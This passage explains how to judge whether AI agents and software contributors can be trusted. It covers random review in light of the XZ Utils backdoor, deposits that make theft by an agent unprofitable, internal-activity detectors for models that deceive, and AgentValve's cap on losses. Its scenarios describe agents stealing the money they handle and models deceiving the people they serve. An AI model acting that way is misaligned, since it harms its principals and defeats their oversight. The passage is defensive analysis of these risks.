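The XZ Utils case shows the limits of random checks. If an expert had closely examined one in ten of Jia Tan's changes at random, the chance of picking at least one of the eight malicious ones would have been 57%. The expert would then have had to recognize it as malicious, and might have done so only after the release. Some companies no longer rely on contributors' records at all. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), several participants assumed that any change could be malicious, whoever had sent it. This is safer but takes more work, because a good record no longer reduces the amount of reviewing.

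Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them instead of the person who ran it. A contributor could then no longer build a reputation from machine translations and automatic spelling corrections. Their approach wouldn't work for an account like Kai Gritun's, where the tool and the contributor are the same.

### Penalties that grow with the record

A vendor has less reason to cheat if cheating would lose it money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that earns fees on the money it handles, but could instead steal some of it and start again with a poor or empty record. A better record attracts more business, which increases both the agent's future fees and the amount it could steal.

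Their baseline figures are a 6% fee and a 70% share that the agent could take. Suppose a dishonest vendor's agent handles $10,000 a month, and the vendor values each month's income 10% less than the previous month's. All the fees from now on are worth $6,000 to the vendor, but theft would bring in $7,000. If a better record raises the volume to $100,000 a month, the fees are worth $60,000 and theft would bring in $70,000, so the gain from stealing rises from $1,000 to $10,000. These figures leave out the cost of starting again and any later income. A more patient vendor, who values each month's income only 5% less than the previous month's, would value the fees on $10,000 a month at $12,000 and would have no reason to steal.

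A deposit can change the result for the impatient vendor. Suppose it has to deposit 20% of the monthly volume and loses the deposit if it cheats. With a monthly volume of $10,000, theft now brings in only $5,000. If tying up the deposit costs 3% a month, the fees are worth $5,400, so honesty is more profitable. But Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits reduce how much an honest agent invests in quality, because extra business becomes less profitable, so they recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents cheating. They also find that misconduct is generally less attractive when the agent would lose its whole record than when it could keep its name with a lower score.

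Such penalties give an incentive to whoever loses the money. If an honest vendor's model has a hidden flaw, a deposit gives the vendor a reason to look for the flaw but doesn't change how the model behaves.

### Evidence from inside the model

Even if trustworthy and untrustworthy agents would produce the same outputs, researchers could look for differences in the models' internal activity. For example, they could train a simple program to recognize patterns that appear when a model is deceiving someone. Suppose this detector flagged 90% of untrustworthy models and 5% of trustworthy ones, and a model initially had a 5% chance of being untrustworthy. If the detector didn't flag the model, that chance would fall to about 0.6%, a reduction that a portfolio of small invoices could not provide. If the detector did flag it, the chance would rise to about 49%. About half of the flagged models would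 therefore be trustworthy, and someone would have to investigate further.

These error rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure for the same reason *U* is. Researchers can train models to deceive and test the detector on them, but a model that became deceptive by accident might show different patterns. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor's customers rarely have.

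### Limiting what misplaced trust can cost

The firm can also limit its losses from trusting the wrong agent. AgentValve, a payment system designed by Zhang, Luo and Kate, does this for markets in which agents pay each other. Each participant limits how much it trusts others with, and a payment goes through only if a chain from the payer to the recipient has enough unused trust. If the payment succeeds, that trust becomes available again; otherwise it is used up.

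Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest one. Even if the dishonest agent creates thousands of fake identities that vouch for each other, the honest agents can lose at most $20 in total, because all the money has to pass through their two links to the dishonest one. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within this kind of limit. However, AgentValve still requires honest new providers to pay for their first link.
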